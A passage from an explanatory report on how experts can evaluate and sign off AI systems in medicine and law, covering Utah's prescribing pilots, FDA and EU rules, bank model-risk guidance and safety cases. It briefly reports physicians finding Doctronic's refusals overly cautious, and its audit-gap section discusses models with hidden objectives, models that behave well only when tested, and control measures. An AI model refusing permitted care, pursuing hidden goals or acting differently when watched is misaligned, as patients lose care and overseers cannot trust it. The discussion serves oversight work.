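Utah is trying the last three stages in public. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for a company, usually for a year, while the state collects data. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names four medical pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements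 and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Doctronic's system, the first of the four, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, and passes difficult cases to a physician. Its review schedule is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Legion's pilot, described in a Utah Department of Commerce fact sheet, renews only psychiatric drugs. Nolla's system, which began seeing patients in October 2026, issues first prescriptions, but only for creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the three stages of review for Nolla's system.

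| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th |
| Physician checks a sample | 5–10% each month | Monthly | Weekly |

Accounts of the later stages differ. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical advisor as saying the second stage covers about 500 more patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in its second stage, but the agreement requires review of all 1,000 patients. An expert should sign a written schedule rather than rely on a company's description of it.

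Doctors had little power over the first pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it, saying they had learned of it only after it launched. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the Nolla pilot. A psychiatrist asked to approve the health assistant should settle before launch whether they can stop it or only advise.

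### What 100 clean cases show

The rule of three puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3% after 100 cases without an error, and about 0.6% after 500. So if physicians found nothing wrong with Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the system could still be making a mistake with about one patient in 33, which may be tolerable for acne cream. Nolla also says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could support a much lower error rate if those cases resembled its patients.

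The psychiatrist would learn almost nothing about the health assistant from the same schedule. If 0.15% of its users are in danger, as OpenAI estimates, there is an 86% chance that nobody in the first 100 users is in danger, and a 47% chance that nobody in the first 500 is. The reviewers could approve every reply without seeing the behavior they were asked to check. The service should therefore count emergencies instead of users, and continue until it has handled 149 without a failure, the number that a 2% limit requires.

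Legion's pilot comes closest to the running example, because its system has to hand a patient over to a human clinician if it detects suicidality or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. The state also set pass marks. Physicians have to agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. But these figures cover all requests. Suppose patients mention suicidal thoughts in five of the first 250 requests and the system misses four. If physicians agree with everything else it does, it scores 98.4% and moves to the next stage. The health assistant therefore needs a separate pass mark for users in danger.

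Review before action is also hard to apply to a conversation. A patient can wait a day for acne cream, but someone who has just taken an overdose can't wait for a psychiatrist to approve a reply. The service could start with shadow running, then open the assistant only during hours when a clinician can watch conversations live and take over.

### Early results from Utah

Doctronic published results from its first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the system declined to renew, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and called it overly cautious in the rest.

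The 97% figure is generous because only disagreements got a second opinion, which could turn them into agreements. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's pass mark. Doctronic didn't have to meet it, because its review plan lists measures, such as agreement with physicians, but sets no required values for them. The reviewers were also the company's own physicians, and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the system about as often as with each other, that the risks from disagreements were generally mild, and that an independent evaluation has begun.

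About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, objects that agreement rates alone can't show that the system is safe to act by itself. It opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. This bias could undermine the review, because seeing the system's wrong answer first may mislead a physician, as it did the clinicians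 in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Two inexpensive precautions would help. Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the system's, and the service could slip known errors into the queue to measure how many they catch.

### A study with a comparison group

Researchers also can't tell from Utah's figures whether patients do better with the system than without it, because that requires a comparison group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI, had one. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Others worked without it.

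Independent physicians then rated a random sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, both relative reductions. Because the raters judged the written record, some of the improvement could reflect better notes. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The results also depended on a deliberate effort to get clinicians to use the tool.

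This is stronger evidence than an agreement rate because it compares care with and without the model under real conditions. But AI Consult's advice always went through a clinician. The study therefore supports using a language model to warn a clinician who might miss that a patient is suicidal. It is much weaker evidence for letting an assistant answer the patient alone.

### Harms that reviewers will not see

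A reviewer can only judge what the record contains. The table gives rough expectations for the health assistant.

| Harm | When review would probably reveal it |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives a crisis line that doesn't operate where the user lives. | Within the first few emergencies, if reviewers check the number. |
| It sends far too many people to emergency help. | Within days, because most users are not in danger. |
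| It misses one emergency in 50. | After a few hundred emergencies, which could take months. |
| Users learn to hide suicidal thoughts so that the conversation will continue. | Perhaps never from single conversations. Logs might show users deleting or rewording messages, as eConsult's did. |
| A user dies a week after a reply that looked acceptable. | Only if someone connects the death to the conversation. |
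| It reveals a lethal dose once in a million conversations. | Probably only after it has happened, through a complaint or an investigation. |

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If a service has 100,000 weekly users, 150 of them in danger, and its assistant misses 2% of those 150, it misses three emergencies a week. Clinicians who read 500 randomly chosen conversations a week would find a missed emergency about once every 67 weeks. They would find more by reading conversations that a separate detector flags, conversations in which the user complained or left abruptly, and conversations with users who later contacted a crisis service. They should still read some at random, because the other methods depend on some sign of a problem.

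Detecting some delayed harms requires following up with the patient. Nolla has patients check in weekly, so it may hear about a skin reaction that no physician could have predicted from the photographs. The health assistant could ask users a day later whether they reached anyone. A missing answer would be hard to interpret, because the people who were harmed most are among the least likely to reply.

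### FDA's trade

FDA is considering how much of this later evidence could replace evidence gathered before release. Its TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot is testing this with selected digital health devices. FDA announced the pilot in December 2025 alongside ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions based on patients' results. A company in TEMPO can ask FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorization before marketing, while the company collects and reports data from real use. FDA planned to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas, including behavioral health.

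A psychiatrist needs to know that a place in TEMPO means FDA has agreed to let patients use the device while the company gathers evidence, but is not an authorization. Payment for results also gives companies a reason to help the average patient, and the average can improve even if the assistant fails the few users who are suicidal.

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises a broader version of the trade for generative AI. Innolitics describes this as accepting more monitoring after release in place of some study beforehand. Monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, with the same pass marks, and reviewing samples. For the health assistant, repeating the benchmarks would detect changes in the model but not in how patients write. Reviewing a sample of real conversations could detect both, although the sample would contain few emergencies.

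Innolitics favors the trade. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model in one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics works for such companies, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument that a study covers only one version is sound, because few language-model products will stay unchanged for long.

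With supervised release, patients may be harmed before monitoring detects a failure. Monitoring also works only if the company looks for failures, recognizes them and reports them. A regulator may find it harder to withdraw a product that thousands of people use than to refuse approval at the start. The public record on existing devices is thin, so there is little reason to assume that companies will publish good evidence later.

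Whether the trade makes sense depends on what is uncertain. Nobody can fully predict how patients will hint at suicidal thoughts, so the service has to learn some of that after release. But it can test whether the assistant responds to a plainly stated suicide plan by running a few hundred simulated conversations, which endanger nobody. The psychiatrist should not let a company postpone that test until after release.

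### Planning changes in advance

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results, which usually means changing the product. After physicians called some of Doctronic's refusals overly cautious, its co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. In its proposal to Utah, the company also promises to use clinical outcomes in further training. But the review schedule is based on a count of patients, and it doesn't restart that count after a change. If a company changes its system after the first 60 of 100 cases without an error, only the last 40 test the new version, and 40 such cases are still consistent with an error rate of about 7%.

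The Nolla pilot has a basic form of change control. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't amend its treatment and safety protocol unless all the parties, including the state's licensing division, approve the change in writing.

For medical devices, FDA has a more detailed tool, the predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes a company expects to make and how it will test each one. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Under FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts, filled in here for the health assistant with illustrative numbers.

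| Part | Entry for the health assistant |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Up to four times a year, the company retrains the assistant on new examples of indirect suicidal language. The underlying model, the users and the required action stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | Two clinicians label each new example. Independent testers run 313 emergencies that the developers have not seen and accept at most two misses. They also run 2,000 ordinary conversations and accept at most 100 referrals. The new version goes to 5% of users first, and the company can restore the old one within an hour. |
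| Impact assessment | The assistant should miss fewer hints but may refer more people needlessly. With 100,000 weekly users, each percentage point of lost specificity means about 1,000 more unnecessary referrals a week. |

The psychiatrist can judge most of this plan, including whether 1,000 extra referrals are an acceptable tradeoff and whether the new examples sound like patients. A statistician should examine two weaknesses that are easy to overlook.

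Repeated attempts increase the chance of passing the test by luck. A version that misses exactly 2% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of passing the test on 313 cases. If the company tries 12 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the company to report those that fail.

Performance can also decline gradually. If a plan allows each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, the assistant could be five points less sensitive after five updates, even though every update followed the rules. Testers should compare each new version with the one the psychiatrist approved, as well as with its predecessor.

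### When the underlying model changes

The health service probably rents its language model from another company over the internet, and that company can retrain the model, change its safety filters or retire it. The psychiatrist's evidence would then describe an assistant that patients no longer use. The new model may well be better overall without catching more emergencies, as Weilnhammer and colleagues' comparison showed.

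A change control plan is a poor fit for this problem because the service has to describe a change before it happens, and it can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. Replacing the model may also change all of the assistant's behavior at once, from how it reads slang to how it responds when a user refuses help. The sign-off should lapse when the model is replaced, unless someone repeats the full evaluation.

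Covington notes that FDA's discussion paper includes questions about change management and third-party foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The law firm Katten adds in its summary that companies may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own. According to Lenz, the paper also covers device master files for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give FDA confidential information directly. With the supplier's permission, a device company can then refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents.

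A supplier could use a master file to show FDA how it trained and tested the model, which a small health service could never find out for itself. The psychiatrist still wouldn't see the file, and it wouldn't show how the finished assistant handles emergencies. The file would help most if the supplier also had to announce changes early enough for its customers to test them.

The service can get some protection by insisting on a contract that guarantees a fixed version of the model, several months' notice before that version is withdrawn, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. During the overlap, it can run the new model on live messages without showing users the replies, and have clinicians read the conversations in which the two models differ on whether the user needs human help. If they differ in 400 of 100,000 conversations, clinicians can manage to read them all.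 This comparison will not reveal emergencies that both models miss, so the service still needs the full test suite. Sending the same set of messages to the assistant every night may also reveal a change that the supplier did not announce.

A sign-off should list the events that end it. For the health assistant, the psychiatrist could require a new one when:

- the supplier changes the underlying model, or the service changes its instructions on emergencies in a way the plan does not cover;
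- the service opens the assistant to teenagers, another language or another country;
- reviewers find more missed emergencies than a limit set before release;
- someone comes to serious harm after a conversation in which the assistant may have failed;
- clinical guidance changes, or the human help changes, for example because the crisis line stops answering at night.

The assistant should also be paused as soon as serious harm occurs, before anyone has established the cause. Utah's agreement with Doctronic similarly lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The health service should name someone who can switch the assistant off at any hour, including weekends, and decide who will answer patients while it is off.

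## Lawyers and regulators outside medicine

The psychiatrist can pause the health assistant after serious harm because people usually recognize an overdose or a death. Legal harm is harder to recognize. If a tenant follows a chatbot's advice and loses an eviction hearing, the advice may have been bad, or the landlord may have had the stronger case. A tenant who never hears of a good defense won't suspect a mistake. Lawyers have nothing like the reading center that checked IDx-DR, so they usually ask whether a competent lawyer would have given the same advice on the facts known at the time.

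Users' opinions can't replace that judgment. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that lay people could tell a language model from a lawyer and still favored the model's advice.

### What lawyers already have to verify

American lawyers are accountable for the court filings they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) mentions a New York attorney whom a court sanctioned for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

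The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' ordinary duties to generative AI. It says lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, but need not become AI experts. They also have to check its output, and how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. Before entering a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its users, they need the client's informed consent.

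A lawyer who is asked to approve an AI system faces three main questions.

| Question | What the lawyer can check | What is harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Are its citations real? | Whether each case exists and supports the point | Whether the system left out a case that matters more |
| Does it protect confidential material? | What the supplier's contract allows it to store, share and use for training | Whether the supplier keeps to the contract |
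| When may it give legal advice? | What the law allows, and whether sample replies comply | How the system will reply to a question nobody has tried |

Even specialist legal tools have needed this checking. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that search legal databases before answering. Between 17% and 33% of the time, the tools stated something false or cited a source that did not support the answer. The products have changed since, so these rates are weak evidence about today's versions. Unsupportive citations are still worth looking for, because a lawyer who only confirms that a case exists will miss them.

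The professional duties apply to one piece of work at a time. A lawyer who files a brief can read all 30 cases it cites, so the tool's mistakes mostly waste time. But a lawyer who approves a chatbot for tenants will see almost none of its answers. If 10,000 tenants ask it about a deadline and it is wrong 2% of the time, 200 people get the wrong date and no lawyer catches it. Rules about checking a document don't set an acceptable error rate for a system, so the approving lawyer needs the same kind of test results as the psychiatrist.

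### Rules drawn from 33 cases

Before anyone can test the tenants' chatbot, a lawyer has to decide what it may say. US states restrict legal advice to licensed lawyers, but it is unclear what counts as advice. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) explains that advice has traditionally meant applying legal information to specific facts. A language model will do this for anyone who uploads a statute and describes their situation.

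Courts have struggled with the boundary too. Cheong and colleagues cite a court that found a booklet about trusts and taxes had crossed it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes a non-lawyer who was convicted in 1967 over a best-selling book on estate planning. The conviction was later overturned on free-speech grounds. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court ruled that LegalZoom could help customers fill in legal forms.

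Cheong and colleagues tried to find workable rules by asking experts to judge cases. In August 2023 they held seven online workshops with 12 attorneys, four members of law faculties, three law students and a researcher, nearly all based in the United States. The 33 cases came from a Reddit forum for legal questions and from one team member's knowledge of legal practice. The workshops had four steps:

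1. Each expert looked through 20 randomly chosen cases and picked two to four.
2. For each case, the expert chose among seven kinds of reply, which ranged from a content warning or a refusal to a recommended action, or wrote a better one.
3. The group discussed the choices and the reasons for them for about half an hour.
4. The researchers sorted the reasons into 25 factors, which concerned the user, the question, the AI's abilities and the effects on people.

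Most experts preferred replies from the middle of the range, such as giving the relevant law or helping the user think through the question. Few wanted the AI to recommend actions, and none chose the content warning. In discussion, they suggested four limits that would keep a chatbot from giving a legal opinion:

- It doesn't judge the legal consequences of the user's own case. It may say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but not that falling asleep in a parked car after drinking could count as drunk driving.
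- It doesn't recommend actions.
- It doesn't predict who will win.
- It doesn't weigh the costs and benefits of a course of action.

Testers could apply these limits much more easily than an instruction to avoid legal advice, because two readers would usually agree on whether a reply predicts who will win. But a chatbot that followed them literally couldn't tell a tenant with a hearing tomorrow to attend it. The approving lawyer would have to add an exception for urgent deadlines, and probably an instruction to send such users to a human lawyer. One participant noted that patients usually need a professional before they can get treatment, while a person with legal advice can fire an employee or file a complaint at once. Bad legal advice may therefore do harm before any professional sees it.

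The experts were most hopeful about chatbots that ask follow-up questions, since lawyers spend much of a first meeting finding out what happened. But the more facts a chatbot draws out, the more damaging its records may be to the user. What a client tells a lawyer is usually privileged, so the other side can't demand it in court. Conversations with a chatbot typically have no such protection, and a company that receives a valid subpoena has to hand them over.

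The health assistant has the same problem when a user who has overdosed mentions illegal drugs. A lawyer might want a warning before the user says more, but the psychiatrist might worry that the warning would end the conversation, so neither can approve the wording alone.

The study is evidence only of which replies this group of experts considered right. Cheong and colleagues report no measure of how much the experts agreed on a given case. They found that experts who used AI more were more open to detailed, personal replies, so a different panel might have accepted different replies. They didn't test whether any model could follow the four limits.

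### Who assesses whom in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a system that the Act classes as high-risk. The company has to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Whether anyone outside the company checks this depends on the type of system.

| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment | Requirements apply from |
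|---|---|---|
| Most uses on the act's own list, such as hiring and credit scoring | The company itself | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric identification | The company if it follows official standards in full, otherwise an outside organization called a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

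After a successful assessment, the company declares that the system complies and puts the CE mark on it. For most uses on the list, no authority reads the evidence beforehand the way FDA does for a medical device, but authorities can demand it later.

Cheong and colleagues write that the act treats AI for "assistance in legal interpretation and application of the law" as high-risk. The category covers systems for courts and bodies that settle disputes, so a chatbot for tenants would probably fall outside it. The health assistant would probably count as high-risk, either as a medical device or because the act lists emergency patient triage systems.

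A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the company planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. This rule is similar to the FDA's change control plans.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article sets no standard for correct interpretation and no way to test it. A company could supply heat maps and claim to comply, although clinicians who saw heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' study still followed a biased model. For the health assistant, interpretation matters less than the power to stop it and monitoring that shows when to stop it, because no overseer reads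 a reply before the patient does.

The dates in the table are new because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to begin in August 2026. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new schedule the most important change in practical terms. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that lawmakers wanted technical standards and support to be ready before enforcement begins.

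Those standards will largely decide what evidence is enough, because authorities presume that companies following an official standard meet the requirements it covers. Outside experts may find the drafting process hard to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A psychiatrist who wants a say in how companies test emergency referrals should try to influence the standard while it is still a draft.

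### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to notify the state of critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu note that it doesn't require an outside audit before release, although an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says New York and Illinois have also passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

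Three bills in Congress, none of which has become law, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4, 2026.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model. |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Models have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release. |
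| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards. |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

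The bills' supporters disagree about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but competing private verifiers could. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It adds that the strength of a requirement to test before release is limited by the agency's staff and tools. A private verifier could hire faster, but if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a strict one may lose customers.

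Some outside checking may begin before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors would examine the general-purpose model underneath the health assistant, not the product patients use.

### Effective challenge in banks

Bank supervisors have a longer history of asking people to question models that others built. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to repay. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on such models (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for "effective challenge", a critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough expertise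 to criticize the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organization to get it changed.

It is useful to check whether anyone signing off has the expertise, standing and independence to do so. Utah's medical licensing board had the expertise to question Doctronic's pilot but not the standing to stop it. A psychiatrist on the health service's staff might have the standing to delay a launch but lack independence if their own department is over budget and counting on the assistant. No psychiatrist is likely to have all the expertise needed, so a statistician should challenge the test results.

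The guidance also covers models that banks buy. The supplier may keep the code and data secret, but the bank should still learn how the model works, validate it and compare its output with actual outcomes. A health service that rents a language model could do much the same, although banks have the advantage of eventually finding out whether a borrower repays.

Effective challenge has clear limits as a precedent. The agencies say they won't criticize a bank merely for not following the guidance, which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave banks to choose suitable controls for it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to sort out many AI problems themselves. According to CRA's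 *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for public input on generative and agentic AI.

### The audit gap

Even independent testers may be unable to verify the claims a law relies on, a problem Seth and Sankarapu call the audit gap. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary policies, and compared the access to a model needed to verify each one's claims with the access independent testers normally get. At the lowest level of access, testers can only send the model messages. Higher levels add documents, then the model's internal activity, then its weights and training data. For all 21, the researchers found that testers lacked the access needed to verify at least one type of claim.

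The main distinction is between claims that behavioral tests can support and claims that also need evidence from inside the model, such as probes and interventions. The health assistant examples are illustrative.

| Type of claim | Example | Tests of behavior | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or errors | It misses fewer than 2% of emergencies in messages like these. | Sufficient | Not needed |
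| The model has an ability | It can recognize a suicide plan written in slang. | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | It hasn't learned to keep users chatting at the cost of referring them. | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model doesn't deceive | It doesn't behave well only when it recognizes a test. | Insufficient | Needed |

The last two rows follow from Santos-Grueiro's argument that tests can't distinguish between models that behave identically during testing. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if independent testers can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion, so a fragile claim may still be true.

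It is less clear that current laws demand such claims. SB 53 explicitly requires a report and notice of incidents. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report is meaningful only if developers can rule out dangers like hidden objectives. California could reply that it requires companies to disclose their assessments but doesn't vouch for the results. Seth and Sankarapu accept that some regulators may have chosen to oversee a company's process because complete verification is impossible. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text, so the count is less reliable than the distinction.

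Defenders of testing point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept evidence about behavior. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what they can do. Aircraft software complicates both arguments. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could test it for long enough to prove the required reliability, yet regulators certify it, largely by examining how engineers develop and check it. The aviation example therefore supports overseeing the development process more than relying on test scores.

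Internal evidence could be just as fragile, which Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal. A probe can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. They suggest a voluntary trial that combines a probe, activation patching and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment, compare the results with thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the check failed. They think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

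The proposed trial doesn't quite match the problem. It accepts only claims that a verifier can check on new examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". That claim resembles the first two rows of the table more than the last two. Seth and Sankarapu say they would reconsider their position if, among other things, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without internal evidence. Even the best method in *AuditBench* missed many planted behaviors, and a better method could still miss a hidden objective.

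For the health assistant, the most useful reply comes from researchers in AI control, who try to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. The service could run a separate keyword check, like eConsult's, that displays the crisis line's number whatever the model writes. The check works the same whether or not the model has a hidden objective, although it will miss users who only hint at suicide. Seth and Sankarapu object that control doesn't answer the legal question, which is often about the model itself. But patients need to know whether they will reach help, and a regulator could ask about that instead.

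Seth and Sankarapu also want laws to treat the two kinds of claim differently. Their best existing example is Singapore's AI Verify, which turns general principles into specific tests and a questionnaire, and mostly keeps to claims that tests can support. A regulator taking this approach could require the health service to report a measured miss rate and show what protects a patient when the model fails, without asking it to certify that the model has no hidden objective.

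## The safety case and who signs which claim

A low miss rate is reassuring only if the specification is right, the test messages resemble real ones and patients get the tested version. A safety case puts these conditions in writing. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a British defense standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

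Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale site in 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators who use safety cases set goals and let companies choose how to meet them, because companies know their own technology best and detailed rules go out of date. The same reasoning applies to language models, but under this approach a company argues for its own product, so someone else has to be able to read the argument and reject it.

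### Building the case

A safety case has five parts:

- The top claim, which is the statement the whole case has to support.
- Sub-claims, which are smaller statements that one person can check.
- The argument, which explains why the sub-claims together are enough.
- Evidence for each sub-claim.
- Stated doubts, which are the known ways each sub-claim could be wrong.

For the health assistant, the top claim might be: "For the next 12 months, when adults writing in English in our own app describe an emergency or an intention to end their life, the assistant is acceptably safe at directing them to human help." The table gives example sub-claims.

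| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specified behavior is right, and the harm it still allows is tolerable. | The specification, and three psychiatrists' verdicts on 300 conversations | One of the three refused 24 replies. | Psychiatrist |
| The test messages resemble what our patients write. | A comparison with 500 anonymized messages from past patients | Patients may write differently to a machine. | Psychiatrist |
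| On messages like these, the assistant misses fewer than 2% of emergencies and needlessly refers fewer than 5% of other users. | 2 misses in 313 emergencies, and 78 referrals in 2,000 ordinary conversations | Each limit holds with 95% confidence, and only if the cases are independent. | Statistician |
| The tests were fair. | New cases, full transcripts and a pass mark fixed in advance | The automated judge overlooks some failures. | Independent evaluator |
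| Patients use the version that the evaluator tested. | Version numbers, the supplier's contract and nightly checks | The supplier could change the model without notice. | Engineer |
| We will notice failures and can stop the assistant. | A monitoring plan and a rehearsed shutdown | Nobody may connect a death with a conversation. | Service manager |

The argument links these claims. The psychiatrist decides what counts as safe enough, and the evaluator and statistician show that the assistant meets that standard on the test messages. That result applies to real users because the test messages resemble patients' messages. The engineer and the manager give reasons to expect the assistant to keep meeting the standard.

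To test the argument, the psychiatrist can suppose that every sub-claim is true and look for ways a patient could still come to harm. For example, all six sub-claims would hold even if the assistant correctly gave out a crisis line that nobody answers at 3 a.m. The case therefore needs a seventh sub-claim, that the human help responds at all hours, supported by call-answering times and signed by the manager. An engineer could easily have missed this gap, and finding it takes no knowledge of AI.

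Small doubts also add up, so the whole case can be unconvincing even when each sub-claim is convincing. If the doubts are unrelated, a reader who is 95% sure of each of the seven sub-claims should be only about 70% sure that all seven are true (0.95^7). However, a false sub-claim doesn't always make the assistant dangerous.

### What the psychiatrist's signature covers

A psychiatrist who signs "the assistant is safe" vouches for a statistical calculation and a software configuration that they can't check. If the safety case is divided into separately signed claims, the psychiatrist signs only a conditional one: "If the assistant stays within these error limits, I accept it for these patients." The psychiatrist should see those limits expressed as numbers of people. For 100,000 weekly users, they allow about three missed emergencies and 5,000 needless referrals a week. The statistician can't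 make the clinical judgment of whether three missed emergencies are too many. If the psychiatrist decides they are, the limit has to change.

The statistician signs the calculation, including any correction for related cases and repeated attempts, but not the choice of messages. The evaluator, who shouldn't work for the service or the developer, vouches that the tests were run as described. The engineer signs for the model version, the instructions and the filters. The manager is accountable for having people on duty at weekends to read the alerts.

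Separate signatures also help the service see what it has to redo after a change. If the supplier replaces the model, the engineer's and the statistician's claims lapse, but the psychiatrist's view of the right behavior remains valid. If clinical guidance changes, the psychiatrist has to reconsider that view, but the version records remain valid.

If five people each sign their own part of the safety case, nobody may read the whole. The top claim also needs a signatory, who checks that the parts fit together and can delay the release.

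### Clinical safety officers

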